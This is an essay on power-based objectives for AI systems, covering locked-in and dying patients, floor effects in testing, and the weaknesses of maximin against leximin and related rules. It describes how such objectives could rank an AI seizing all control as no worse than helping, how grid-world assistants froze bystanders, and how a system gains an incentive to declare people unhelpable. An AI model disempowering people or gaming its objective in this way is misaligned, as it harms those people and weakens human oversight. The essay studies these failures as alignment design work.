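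People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and most can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026) cites a French survey of 44 locked-in patients who were diagnosed an average of 78 days late, and in some cases more than four years late. Someone measuring these patients' power during that delay would probably have found none.

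The researchers worked with 42 patients, of whom 11 were locked-in and the rest unresponsive or minimally conscious. The patients imagined moving different limbs while a computer classified the movements from their EEG. Its accuracy was significantly better than chance for 74% of the patients, and nine in ten of those went on to answer yes/no questions. The rule for moving patients on to training is the third analysis that Gorenshtein and colleagues found unreliable. It gave positive results for 22% of patients who had received no command. Adding a check against randomly shuffled labels, which du Bois and colleagues also report, reduced this to 2%.

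Du Bois and colleagues treat 70% accuracy as the threshold for a usable system. By the empowerment formula, a yes/no answer at that accuracy scores 0.12 bits. If the system asks the same question nine times and takes the majority answer, accuracy rises to 90% and the score to 0.53 bits, provided the errors are independent. That would take about two minutes at the speed of these sessions. An AI system could therefore raise such a patient's power by repeating its questions, without any new equipment.

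Asking again matters even more under the 2025 goal-counting score, where a system scores higher if it ignores yes/no answers that are right less than about 71% of the time. Repeating the question nine times raises the score from −0.03 to 0.70.

*Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes a woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Since receiving a brain implant in November 2015, she has been able to produce a "click" by trying to tap the fingers of her right hand. If she keeps trying for longer than about 7.6 seconds, a window opens from which she can call a carer. *Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Melby, Asok Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no standard way to measure how well such devices work for people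 with ALS. This means the devices are still difficult to compare, and two clinics might reasonably disagree about whether technology can help the same patient.

ALS also shows how a dying person can lose control and regain it several times. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes patients who could no longer operate their previous switch. After a training session, all of them could use a new type of switch, and all still could six months later. At twelve months, 45% were still using it, seven had died, and three had changed to eye-tracking devices. Anyone who had tested these patients only with their old switches would have concluded that they had no control left.

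Most dying people don't have months for a programme with dozens of practice sessions. If they can still talk, the obvious test is to ask them. They may be able to decide who visits, where they die, or whether to accept a stronger painkiller that will make them drowsy.

Questionnaires can help organise that conversation. The ICECAP Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM), which applies the capability approach to the end of life, covers seven areas: having a say in decisions, being with people who care, physical suffering, emotional suffering, dignity, support and preparation. Only the first is close to a power score. Relieving someone's pain is well worth doing and could improve their overall score, but it may not give them any more control. In the last days of life, a relative or nurse often has to answer the questionnaire on the person's behalf.

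Many people are unconscious in their final hours, and perhaps nothing could restore their ability to choose before they die. If lighter sedation would briefly restore that ability but leave the person in severe pain, their power score can be raised, though that alone is no reason to raise it.

### When many people get the lowest score

Psychologists call it a floor effect when a test gives many people its lowest score although their abilities differ. Intelligence tests have this problem when used with people with intellectual disabilities. Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, examined the results of 311 people with autism or fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition. All had an IQ below 70 and the lowest possible score on at least one of the test's ten parts. Depending on the part,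 between 43% and 84% of them got the lowest score. On one part, people who earned anywhere from 0 to 24 points could all get the same score of 1.

Two of the participants, Alex and Jake, had an IQ of 40 and the lowest score on every part of the test. On a separate scale of everyday skills, Alex scored 61 and Jake 32.

Sansone and colleagues recovered some of the lost differences by going back to the points people had earned. If r is a person's points, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for people of the same age in the general population, then

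z = (r − μ) / σ, and the new score is 10 + 3z.

A ten-year-old who earns 10 points where the average is 24.31 and the standard deviation is 3.37 has a z-score of −4.25 and a new score of −2.75, whereas the usual method gives no score below 1. The new scores accounted for 3 to 8 percentage points more of the variation between people in vocabulary, reasoning and everyday skills than the old ones did, a modest improvement.

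Other researchers have extended the test's conversion tables to cover lower scores or used age equivalents, which express a result as the age at which it would be typical. Some have left people at the floor out of their analyses. Doing that for a worst-off-first objective would remove the people it is supposed to put first.

Rescoring works only for people who earned some points, because no formula can distinguish between people who earned none. In one part of the test, 47% of participants earned none, and they need easier tasks. The choice of test also matters. *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome* reports that about half of these adults got the lowest raw score on one intelligence test, but very few did on another.

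If the software rounds small power scores to zero, the designer can go back to the unrounded estimates. If everyone scores zero because the only test uses a touchscreen, the designer has to add an easier test, such as one that uses a sensor for eyelid movements or gaze. Measuring low scores more finely also makes noise more visible, which is dangerous under rules that let a very small gain in the lowest scores outrank everything else.

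### A procedure, and what mistakes cost

These experiments suggest the following order of work.

1. Find a signal the person can produce and an outcome they may care about. Try at different times of day, and treat pain first. Lancioni and colleagues kept a sound for their 2025 study only if staff saw a positive reaction to at least half of ten or more presentations.
2. Connect the signal to the outcome, then disconnect it, then provide the outcome whatever the person does. Someone who is using the signal on purpose should produce it more often when it is connected.
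3. Link two signals to two different outcomes, then swap the outcomes. If the person changes signals to keep getting the same outcome, they are choosing it, and how consistently they do so gives an estimate in bits.
4. If nothing happens, check the test on people who are known to have control and on recordings made without any instruction. Then try a different kind of test.
5. If the person can choose but nothing responds to them, list the equipment and people that could change this, including anyone the AI system can only ask.
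6. Record the result and set a date for the next attempt.

Swapping the outcomes in step 3 distinguishes choice from habit and involuntary movement. If a patient's involuntary twitches switch on coloured lights, the twitching will stay the same when the colours are swapped. The swap is harder to use with someone who has only one signal or learns slowly, so failing this step doesn't invalidate a success at step 2.

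If the system overlooks real control, the person gets no switch. An unresponsive patient may die as a result, because doctors and families consider signs of awareness when they decide whether to withdraw life support. Detecting control that isn't there wastes time and money and may give a family false hope. It becomes dangerous when someone acts on the answers, for example by stopping a patient's treatment because of a "yes" that was really noise.

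The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the action being considered. Offering someone a $550 set of switches requires hardly any, since the trial will show whether they use them, but acting on an answer about medical treatment requires a great deal.

Mistaking missing equipment for missing ability is also harmful, because people then stop looking for the equipment. This is probably the easiest mistake to correct, but someone has to look beyond what the AI system can do by itself.

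### Why the label needs a date

Applied to the people in this section, the evidence gives different answers.

| Person | Is the score unraisable? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy newborn | No, if someone connects sucking or another movement to an outcome | Growth, within weeks |
| Adult with profound disability who reacts to sounds and has a usable movement | Usually not | A different switch or reward |
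| Locked-in patient who can move their eyes | No | Loss of eye movement, after which a brain-computer interface may help |
| Unresponsive patient after a head injury | Unknown until several kinds of test have failed | Recovery, or a more sensitive test |
| Patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest, with no response to several kinds of test | Probably, for now | Recovery, or a more sensitive test |
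| Unconscious person in the last hours of life | Almost certainly, unless sedation is the cause | Very little in the time left |

Only the last two rows come close to what the four-person example assumes about Ana. Even those leave some doubt, because 4 of the 45 patients with oxygen loss in the study by Bodien and colleagues did respond.

Several of these answers would have been different in the past. Until 2006, doctors had no established way to detect awareness in patients who seemed vegetative. That year, Adrian Owen and colleagues used functional MRI to detect it in one such patient. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* recounts that another patient later answered five of six questions about their own life correctly by imagining playing tennis for "yes" and walking around the house for "no". Twenty years ago, it would have been reasonable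 to say that patient's score could not be raised, and in a hospital without a scanner that might still be correct today.

People also change over time. In the study by Bodien and colleagues, the typical time since injury was 10.7 months for patients with hidden responses and 4.3 months for those without. Some patients may have recovered the ability to respond, but those who survive longer may also have been different from the start.

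A useful label would state the AI system, the help available to it, the tests and their error rates, the date, and when the next review is due. For example, it might read, "No way found to raise this score with switches, eye tracking or EEG, including through the hospital's therapists; December 2026; test again in March." The review should come sooner for a newborn or a recently injured patient than for someone whose condition has been stable for years.

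The AI system should not have the final say on whether a person's power can be raised. If labelling someone's score unraisable removes a hard-to-help person from its objective, the system has an incentive to stop looking for ways to raise it. A clinician or therapist who gains nothing from the answer should be able to overrule the system, and a family member who has noticed, for example, that the person always turns towards the window when the radio is on should be able to ask for another test.

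## Why the minimum stops distinguishing options, and how leximin moves on

If one person's power score stays at the floor whatever an AI system does, maximin rates all the system's options as equally good, including helping someone, doing nothing and taking control away from everyone. Leximin avoids this by comparing the next-lowest scores, but only when the lowest scores tie exactly, which estimated scores hardly ever do.

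### One fixed score is enough

Let f be the floor, and suppose that person i scores f under every option. The lowest score under option a can't be above f, because person i's score is in the list. It can't be below f either, because nobody can score below the floor. So

min{s₁(a), …, sₙ(a)} = f for every option a,

and maximin ranks all the options equally.

In the four-person example, Ana scores 0 under all four options, so the minimum is 0 under all four. Maximin therefore ranks helping Cora and the AI taking all control equally. If a million more people were added and each lost ten bits, the minimum would still be 0, so the objective protects nobody else while Ana is in the calculation.

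The minimum stops distinguishing options whenever every option leaves someone at the floor, even if it is a different person each time. A fixed score above the floor causes a similar problem. If Ana's score stays at c, the minimum is c or the lowest score among the others, whichever is smaller, so maximin responds to scores falling below c but not to changes above it. This matters for the 2025 goal-counting score, where a person without influence in unpredictable surroundings can score −3. If Ana stays at 0 on that measure, maximin would rank an option lower for pushing Cora down to −3, but would not rank it higher for raising her from 1 bit to 3.

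If dying people spend a week at the floor on average, as guessed earlier, about one person in 6,800 is there at any moment. A system that serves 4,700 typical people would then have an even chance of including at least one of them.

A system that learns by trial and error does no better. In a common family of training methods, called policy gradients, actions that earn more reward become more likely. Write π(a) for the probability that the system takes action a, R(a) for the reward, and ∇ for the effect of small changes to the system's internal settings. The average adjustment in training is then

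Σₐ R(a) ∇π(a).

If the reward is the same number R for every action, this equals R ∇Σₐ π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The system then learns nothing about anyone's power from training, just as it would learn nothing in an environment that no action can solve. Its behavior depends on something else. If the designer has added a small bonus for saving electricity, that bonus is in practice the whole objective, and the system might earn it by taking away everyone's thermostats.

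### People outside the objective

When the minimum can't change, the objective effectively leaves out Cora and Dev. Yang and colleagues' grid-world experiments give some idea of what can happen to people in that position. They generated 400 layouts on a 5-by-5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The first could only push boxes, the second could push or pull them, the third could move any box from anywhere, and the fourth could do the same as the third and also freeze the bystander for three moves. In each layout, they compared an objective that rewarded the user's control over future states with one that had the assistant infer the user's goal and help with it.

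The bystander lost power most often, in 96% of layouts, when the assistant inferred the user's goal and could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements acted as noise around the user's goal and that freezing removed it. An assistant with the same abilities that was trained on the user's control disempowered the bystander in only 27% of layouts. Some of the harm came from inaction, as in one layout where the bystander started out boxed into a corner and the assistant learned to leave the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

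These assistants served a user, whereas a system with a constant objective has no reason to freeze or free anyone. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a maximin system would do harm, but they do show that people left out of an objective aren't safe.

In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues also tried a joint objective that added the user's and the bystander's scores with equal weights. In 106 of these layouts, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's score in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, and the user reached fewer goals.

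The minimum of the two scores was not tested. It might work reasonably well in a grid where the assistant can help both people. But if the grid also held a third person, walled in on all sides, the minimum would be 0 whatever the assistant did. The sum would still distinguish the assistant's options, because the third person would add the same amount to every total.

### The drowning effect

Researchers in fuzzy decision theory, which deals with requirements that can be partly met, had already found this defect in the 1990s. Suppose a hospital rates, from 0 to 1, how well each possible rota meets each nurse's request. The usual method judges a rota by its lowest rating. If one nurse has asked for something impossible, every rota scores 0, and a rota that suits all the other nurses does no better than one that suits nobody. Dubois and Fortemps (1999), in *Computing improved optimal solutions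 to max–min flexible constraint satisfaction problems*, call this the drowning effect. Dubois, Fargier and Prade describe the method's ranking as "very coarse" in *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment*.

Using the minimum gives each requirement something like a veto, so a planner can't make up for ignoring one by satisfying the others very well. Maximin appeals to designers of power objectives for much the same reason. But if every option is vetoed, the vetoes can't help anyone choose between them.

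Dubois and Fortemps describe two ways to compare options with the same minimum, leximin and discrimin. Discrimin compares two options only on the requirements that they satisfy to different degrees. Ana and Ben score the same whether the system helps Cora or takes all control, so discrimin leaves out their scores. The lower of the two remaining scores is 3 bits if the system helps Cora and 0 if it takes control, so discrimin ranks helping Cora higher.

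Discrimin can't rank some pairs of options that leave different people at the bottom. Suppose a ward has one eye tracker and two patients who each score 0 without it. Whoever gets it, the other patient is left with 0. Both patients' scores depend on the decision, so discrimin can't rank the two choices, even if one of them also gives a third patient 5 extra bits. Leximin ranks options the same way as discrimin whenever discrimin can rank them, and it can also rank these two.

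Scores that nobody can raise also occur in ordinary planning. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, assigned 50 neighbourhoods to emergency shelters and measured how far people would have to travel. Some neighbourhoods were far from every possible site, so they stayed badly off even with high priority. Under maximin, only the most remote neighbourhood would have counted towards fairness, so the planners could have treated the other badly placed ones arbitrarily.

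### Leximin, one position at a time

To apply leximin to the four-person example, sort the scores under each option from lowest to highest.

| Option | Lowest | Second-lowest | Third-lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2. Help Cora | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Run a very costly programme for Ben | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4. The AI takes all control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

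The lowest scores all tie at 0, so leximin compares the second-lowest scores. Option 3 has 0.001 bits and the others have 0, which puts option 3 first. The other three options still tie, so leximin compares their third-lowest scores. Option 2 has 3 bits, option 1 has 1 and option 4 has 0. The full order is therefore 3, 2, 1, 4.

This ranking puts taking all control last and helping Cora above doing nothing, as most people would want. It also puts the costly programme for Ben first, which many will object to on moral grounds.

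With a short list of options, a designer can simply sort and compare. Often, though, a system has to divide something up, such as a therapist's time, and there are too many possible divisions to list. A common method for such problems, which Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, say researchers have independently proposed many times, works like this:

1. Find the highest level that everyone can reach at the same time.
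2. Find the people who can't go above that level without someone else falling below it.
3. Fix those people's scores at that level.
4. Repeat with everyone else, keeping the fixed scores, until nobody is left.

Suppose the system has six hours of a therapist's time to share out. Ana's score stays at 0 however the hours are shared. Each hour would raise Ben's score by 0.25 bits, up to a limit of 1 bit. Cora starts at 1 and Dev at 4, and each hour would raise either one's score by 0.5 bits. In the first round, the highest level that everyone can reach is 0, because Ana can't go higher. She is the only one who can't, so the system fixes her score at 0 and continues with the others.

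The highest level the other three can all reach is 1 bit, which takes four hours with Ben and brings him to his limit. Cora gets the remaining two hours and rises to 2 bits, and Dev stays at 4. In this procedure, one person who can't be helped adds a round of calculation but doesn't stop the others from being helped. Maximin would have stopped after that round and allowed any use of the six hours, including leaving them unused.

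The method can get stuck when the options are all-or-nothing. With the single eye tracker, both patients can reach only level 0 together, but either one alone could go higher, so nobody's score can be fixed. Fixing positions in the ranking of scores is safer than fixing people. The system first maximizes the lowest score, then maximizes the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on.

If the two patients would gain equally from the tracker, leximin still ranks the two choices as equal. Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, suggest a lottery in such cases, so that each side has a fair chance. Judged by average scores, a lottery for a tracker worth 3 bits gives each patient 1.5 bits, which leximin ranks above 0 and 3, although one patient will still go without the tracker.

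### Separability

Leximin can still distinguish between options when Ana scores 0 under each, because it satisfies separability, the condition that people whose scores are the same under two options do not affect how those options are ranked. Maximin violates this condition. If Cora and Dev were the only people, maximin would rank helping Cora (3 and 4 bits) above taking all control (0 and 0). Adding Ana, who scores 0 either way, makes maximin rank the two options equally.

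This can't happen under leximin. Suppose two sorted lists first differ at position k, where one has x and the other has the smaller number y. Now add a person who scores c in both.

- If c is at most y, it goes in at or before position k in both lists. The lists then first differ one place later, where it is still x against y.
- If c is greater than y, the list with y keeps it at position k. The other list now has either x or c there, whichever is smaller, and both are greater than y.

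Either way, the same list wins. One can repeat the argument for any number of people whom the choice doesn't affect.

Designers therefore don't need to know Ana's score, but they do need to establish that nothing the system does would change it. Leximin ranks the options the same way whether their formula gives her 0, −3 or 5.65 bits.

A theorem Peter Hammond proved in 1976 helps explain why leximin is so central among worst-off-first rules. It shows that leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that meets three conditions. First, it must not matter who has which score. Second, an option must be better if someone gains and nobody loses. Third, if Cora has less than Dev under both options, and the only changes are that she gains and he loses, the change must not count as worse, however small her gain or large his loss. Maximin fails the second condition, because when the worst-off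 person's score can't be raised, it doesn't count helping Cora as better than doing nothing.

To derive leximin, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers kept Hammond's first two conditions, added separability, and assumed that a ranking may use only who has more than whom, not how much more. Only leximin and its mirror image, which puts the best-off first, satisfy these conditions, and a very weak fairness requirement rules out the mirror image.

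The assumption about "who has more" has an advantage for power scores, because leximin gives the same ranking whether a designer counts in bits or in numbers of outcomes. But a designer also has the most reason to question this assumption, because bits measure how much more power one person has than another, and leximin ignores that information. That is why 0.001 bits for Ben can outweigh 2.5 bits for Cora and 2 for Dev. If a ranking may use the size of the differences, weighted sum rules also satisfy separability, since a person whose score doesn't change adds the same amount to both totals.

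Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, points out that limiting comparisons to "more" and "less" isn't an egalitarian idea, because one can't say how unequal people are without measuring the gaps between them. Barrett also notes that separability is controversial. Some philosophers hold that egalitarians have to reject it, because to an egalitarian the importance of Dev's advantage depends on how little others have. That may be a reasonable view of justice, but in an AI system it would mean that the help Cora gets could depend on whether there is a coma patient across town.

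### When ties disappear

Leximin moves on from Ana only if her score is exactly the same under every option. If the system estimates that Ana has 0.0003 bits when it does nothing and 0.0001 bits when it helps Cora, leximin ranks doing nothing above helping Cora.

This would happen quite often. Suppose the system's estimates of low scores contain independent errors much larger than 0.001 bits but much smaller than 0.5 bits. Options 1, 2 and 3 each have two people at or very near 0, and option 4, taking control, has four. The system chooses the option with the highest estimate for its worst-off person. It would choose option 4 one time in ten, and each of the others about three times in ten. Option 4 wins less often only because it leaves more people at 0, which makes an unusually low estimate more likely.

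The system can avoid some of these errors by simulating every option with the same random numbers. The error in Ana's score may then be the same for every option, which restores the tie. This doesn't help if the difference is real. An experimental treatment with a one-in-a-million chance of giving Ana a reliable two-way choice is worth a millionth of a bit to her on average. Under leximin, that is enough to outrank helping Cora, even if the treatment takes away most of Cora's and Dev's power, as long as neither of them drops to 0.

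Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, show how an error at the bottom can spread upwards. They tried to reduce prediction models' error rate for the worst-served group of people, then for the next worst, and so on. In their example, one model is wrong 50% of the time for groups A and B and never for group C. A second is wrong slightly more than 50% of the time for A, never for B, and 50% of the time for C. The system may also choose between the models at random for each prediction.

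Exact leximin uses only the first model, since any use of the second makes things slightly worse for A. If the system overestimates the lowest achievable error rate for A by a tiny amount, it may use each model half the time. A's error rate then hardly changes, while B's drops from 50% to 25% and C's rises from 0 to 25%. Many people would prefer this outcome, so the mistake isn't necessarily harmful. But a designer can't be comfortable with a rule that makes group C's result depend on a mistake about group A's that is too small to measure.

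Errors can also break the step-by-step method. In an example from Hartman and colleagues, two people share one unit of something, and the software returns 0.49 each instead of the correct 0.5. Either person could then have 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the method finds nobody to fix and may never finish. Hartman and colleagues adapt a version that fixes positions instead of people and always finishes. If each step gets within 10% of the best possible value, the final result is within about 11% of leximin, by their definition of approximation.

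### Approximate leximin

The obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties. But if this is done separately for each pair of options, the ranking can go round in circles. Suppose differences under 0.01 bits count as ties, and three options give two people these scores:

| Option | Worse-off person | Better-off person |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 0.006 | 2 |
| Z | 0.012 | 1 |

X beats Y, because the lower scores count as tied and 3 is more than 2. Y beats Z in the same way. But Z beats X, because their lower scores differ by 0.012, which is too much to count as a tie. Whatever the system chooses, it ranks another option higher, and its decision may depend on the order in which it considers the options.

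Hartman and colleagues avoid circles with a more cautious definition. In its simplest form, with a tolerance of ε (epsilon), option a is clearly better than option b if, for some position k,

s₍ⱼ₎(a) ≥ s₍ⱼ₎(b) for every j < k, and s₍ₖ₎(a) > s₍ₖ₎(b) + ε.

So a has to be better by more than ε at one position and no worse at any lower position. An option is acceptable if no other option is clearly better.

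With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, this definition rules out doing nothing and taking all control, since helping Cora is clearly better than both. It allows both helping Cora and the costly programme for Ben. The programme isn't clearly better than helping Cora, because its advantage of 0.001 bits is below the tolerance. Helping Cora isn't clearly better either, because it leaves the second-lowest score slightly lower. A person would have to choose between them, or the designer would have to add another rule.

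The definition works well with software that stops slightly short of the best answer, but less well when the scores themselves contain errors. If errors make the lowest estimated score slightly higher under option 4 than under each of the others, none of the others counts as clearly better, and option 4, taking all control, becomes acceptable. Henzinger and colleagues, whose earlier definition is a special case of this one, prove that it can fail when scores are noisy. They offer a stricter version that still works with noisy scores, but sometimes no option meets it.

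Rounding is cruder but probably more useful for people at the floor. If the system rounds every score down to the nearest 0.01 bits before applying leximin, Ana and Ben tie at 0 under all four options, and the order becomes 2, 1, 3, 4. The ranking cannot go in circles, because each option has one fixed list of rounded scores. However, real gains of less than 0.01 bits may not count. A system that judged each step separately might never begin a programme that raises someone's power by 0.004 bits a week, although a year of it would add about 0.2 bits. The system should therefore compare whole programmes. Small errors can also still change the rounded score of anyone close to a rounding boundary.

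Henzinger and colleagues give another reason to ignore tiny differences, which applies even when measurements are perfect. Exact leximin prefers giving every group 0.01 to giving one group 0 and all others 1. They suggest that an approximate rule may sometimes be better than the exact one, not just easier to compute.

A learning system usually needs a single number as its reward, and no single formula reproduces leximin in every problem. One can get close by choosing the option with the smallest value of

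Σᵢ exp(−c sᵢ),

where a larger c gives more weight to low scores. In the four-person example, this picks helping Cora at c = 9 and the programme for Ben at c = 10. Ana adds the same amount to every total, so she can't affect the result.

Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, showed that this formula approaches leximin as c grows whenever the possible results are stable, meaning that a small enough tolerance in the step-by-step method always leads close to the exact answer. The average results of lotteries over a finite list of options are stable, but some other sets are not. In one smooth, curved example, leximin gives the best-off person a score of 1, but the method can stop at 0.75 however small the tolerance.

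The speed of convergence is more worrying. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the two lowest scores get close to their leximin values quickly, with a shortfall of at most roughly (log n)/c. From the third-lowest score upwards, convergence can be arbitrarily slow, even with simple sets of options. In the four-person example, Ana and Ben have the two lowest scores, so the guarantee does not cover Cora, who is third. In a city with hundreds of people at the floor, it covers none of the people the system could most easily help.

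### Treating everyone near the bottom alike

Another approach gives priority to a whole group instead of one person. Hooker and Williams proposed a rule of this kind in 2012, which Chen and Hooker examine. The designer chooses a distance Δ (delta), and everyone within Δ of the lowest score counts as though they had the lowest score. People further up count for what they have beyond that distance. With n people, the value of an option is

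F = (n − 1)Δ + n s₍₁₎ + Σᵢ max(0, sᵢ − s₍₁₎ − Δ).

When Δ = 0, this is the ordinary total, and when Δ is very large, it becomes maximin. Δ has the same units as the scores, so a designer can ask, for example, whether someone with 2 bits more than the worst-off person still deserves priority.

Since Ana is always at 0, the four options have these values:

| Option | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 |
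|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 2. Help Cora | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 3. Run a very costly programme for Ben | 2.501 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 4. The AI takes all control | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

At Δ = 1 the rule gives a sensible order. At Δ = 3 it no longer distinguishes helping Cora from doing nothing, because she counts as having Ana's score either way. At Δ = 4 everyone counts as having Ana's score, so all four options tie. A designer who raises Δ to protect more people therefore brings back the problem with maximin. Chen and Hooker found this flat region when they fixed one of three people at 0. Hooker and Williams had broken such ties by adding a small multiple of the total, but then the total decides almost everything except how the very worst-off fare.

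Chen and Hooker's repair resembles the leximin procedure. It settles the worst-off person's score first, then gives priority to the next person, and continues until it reaches someone whose score is more than Δ above the lowest, after which it maximises the total. With Δ = 3, this means helping Cora. Chen and Hooker also tested both rules on a health budget for 33 groups of patients. As Δ increased, the original rule began funding dialysis for the less seriously ill patients first, while the new rule started with the most seriously ill.

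Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, examine another version. They point out that Rawls did not mean his principle to apply literally to the single worst-off individual. Their rule adds up everyone's scores, counting each only up to a cut-off a fixed distance above the lowest score. If two options tie, the one with the higher full total ranks first. With a distance of 3 bits, helping Cora scores 6, doing nothing 4, the programme for Ben 2.501 and taking all control 0. The order is the same at 1 bit and at 4, so this rule still distinguishes the options, unlike Hooker and Williams's.

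The rule has a different weakness when someone is always at the floor. Suppose the distance is 1 bit, and one option gives Cora 1 bit and Dev 4, while the other gives them 2 each. If they are the only people, the rule chooses the second option, by 4 to 3. If Ana is there too, with 0 either way, the cut-off drops to 1 bit and both options score 2. The full total then breaks the tie in favour of the first option, which gives Ana nothing and leaves Cora 1 bit worse off. Like maximin, the rule violates separability, because the worst-off person's power affects how it ranks options for everyone else. A cut-off at a fixed number of bits would avoid this.

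Tungodden and Vallentyne also considered using a single cut-off for both options in each comparison, based on the lower of the two options' minimum scores. They found that this can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. This can't happen if someone is at the floor under every option, because the cut-off is then the same in every comparison.

In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that a compromise of this kind cannot meet two modest requirements without giving up something else a designer might want. The first is that for any gain to a worst-off person, there is some loss so small that it doesn't outweigh the gain, however many of the best-off people suffer it. The second is that a tiny loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough. No ranking can meet both if it also never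 ranks options in a circle, prefers whatever is better for everybody, and gives the same verdict when each person is replaced by several copies. Leximin fails the second requirement because it never accepts a loss to the worst-off, however much everyone else gains. A weighted sum rule fails the first because enough tiny losses among the best-off can outweigh a substantial gain to the worst-off.

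## When a tiny gain at the bottom outranks everything else

Leximin ranks the very costly programme for Ben above helping Cora because Ben gains 0.001 bits, and it would do so even if Cora and Dev lost more. Suppose the programme left Cora and Dev with only 0.0005 bits each. The sorted scores would be 0, 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.001, and leximin would still rank them above the 0, 0, 3 and 4 that result from helping Cora. The four people would then have 0.002 bits between them, which is practically the same as the AI taking all control, the outcome that leximin ranks last.

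### A jump at zero

Let g be the largest gain in Ben's score that any option offers. The losses that leximin accepts for his sake depend on g as follows:

- If g = 0, it accepts no loss to Cora or Dev.
- If g > 0, it accepts any loss that leaves both of them above 0.

Gaining a thousandth of a bit therefore gives Ben as strong a claim as gaining a whole bit would. The system skips him if a clinician judges that nothing can raise his score, but gives him first claim on nearly everything Cora and Dev have if the clinician thinks a treatment might add 0.001 bits.

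No practical test could tell these two situations apart. By the empowerment formula, a yes/no signal worth 0.001 bits is right about 51.9% of the time. A tester would need roughly 5,700 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

The economist John Harsanyi objected to the same kind of jump in decisions under risk. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York choosing between a tedious local job and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin compares only the worst possible outcomes, so it requires the New York job however small the risk of a crash. If the risk were exactly zero, it would require the Chicago job.

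Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". They need separate defences, but an AI system that works with average scores combines them, because it treats a tiny chance of helping Ben a lot as a guaranteed tiny gain.

### The original cases

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people choosing their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it would allow inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. He called this the difference principle. Economists recognised it as a form of maximin and soon produced counterexamples.

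*Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (Arrow, 1973) describes medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require a society to adopt them. Rawls answered that such conflicts won't arise in practice, because in an actual society, better prospects for the advantaged continually improve the position of the worst-off. He called this close-knittedness.

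Arrow found this plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He added that if everyone's satisfaction did rise and fall together, maximin would recommend the same policies as adding up satisfaction, and Rawls would have no distinctive principle. Close-knittedness is even less helpful with power scores, because what happens to Dev doesn't affect Ana's score and hardly changes Ben's.

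Harsanyi gives three cases of his own. His language is dated and includes a term for people with intellectual disabilities that many now find offensive.

In the first, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only several months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. This doesn't follow if the rule compares power scores after the decision. Whoever goes without the drug dies, so if death counts as 0 bits, the lowest score is 0 either way. Leximin then compares the survivors' scores and favours treating the patient who would have more power. To get Harsanyi's result, the rule has to compare how well the patients were doing beforehand, or over their whole lives.

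In the second, society can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent or give remedial training to someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. Harsanyi regards the second benefit as trivial, which it may be in his terms but might not be when measured in bits. If being able to tie their shoes lets someone go out without waiting for a carer, they gain a reliable choice between two options, worth up to 1 bit. A student with 1,000 options would need another 1,000 to gain 1 bit. Even adding up everyone's power scores might therefore favour the remedial training.

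In the third case, an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but society can pay for it only by denying some of its most brilliant members any higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many students lose their places. This case carries over almost unchanged to the programme for Ben.

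According to Harsanyi, Rawls knew about such implications and thought them morally right because they followed from Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. On this reasoning, denying Ben the programme because others would gain more from the money would treat him as a means to their satisfaction.

Harsanyi replies that using someone as a means normally involves using their body or abilities, or perhaps their property. A person who doesn't receive a resource they had no prior right to hasn't been used. And if favouring a large need over a small one did treat someone as a mere means, favouring the small need would be a worse offence against the other person. This seems a good answer, and it is stronger in the four-person example, where if anyone is being used for another person's benefit, it is Cora and Dev, because the programme halves the power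 they already have.

### Institutions and single decisions

Rawls also replied, in a passage that Harsanyi quotes from the 1974 paper, that maximin isn't meant for small-scale situations, such as a doctor deciding how to treat patients. He called it "a macro not a micro principle".

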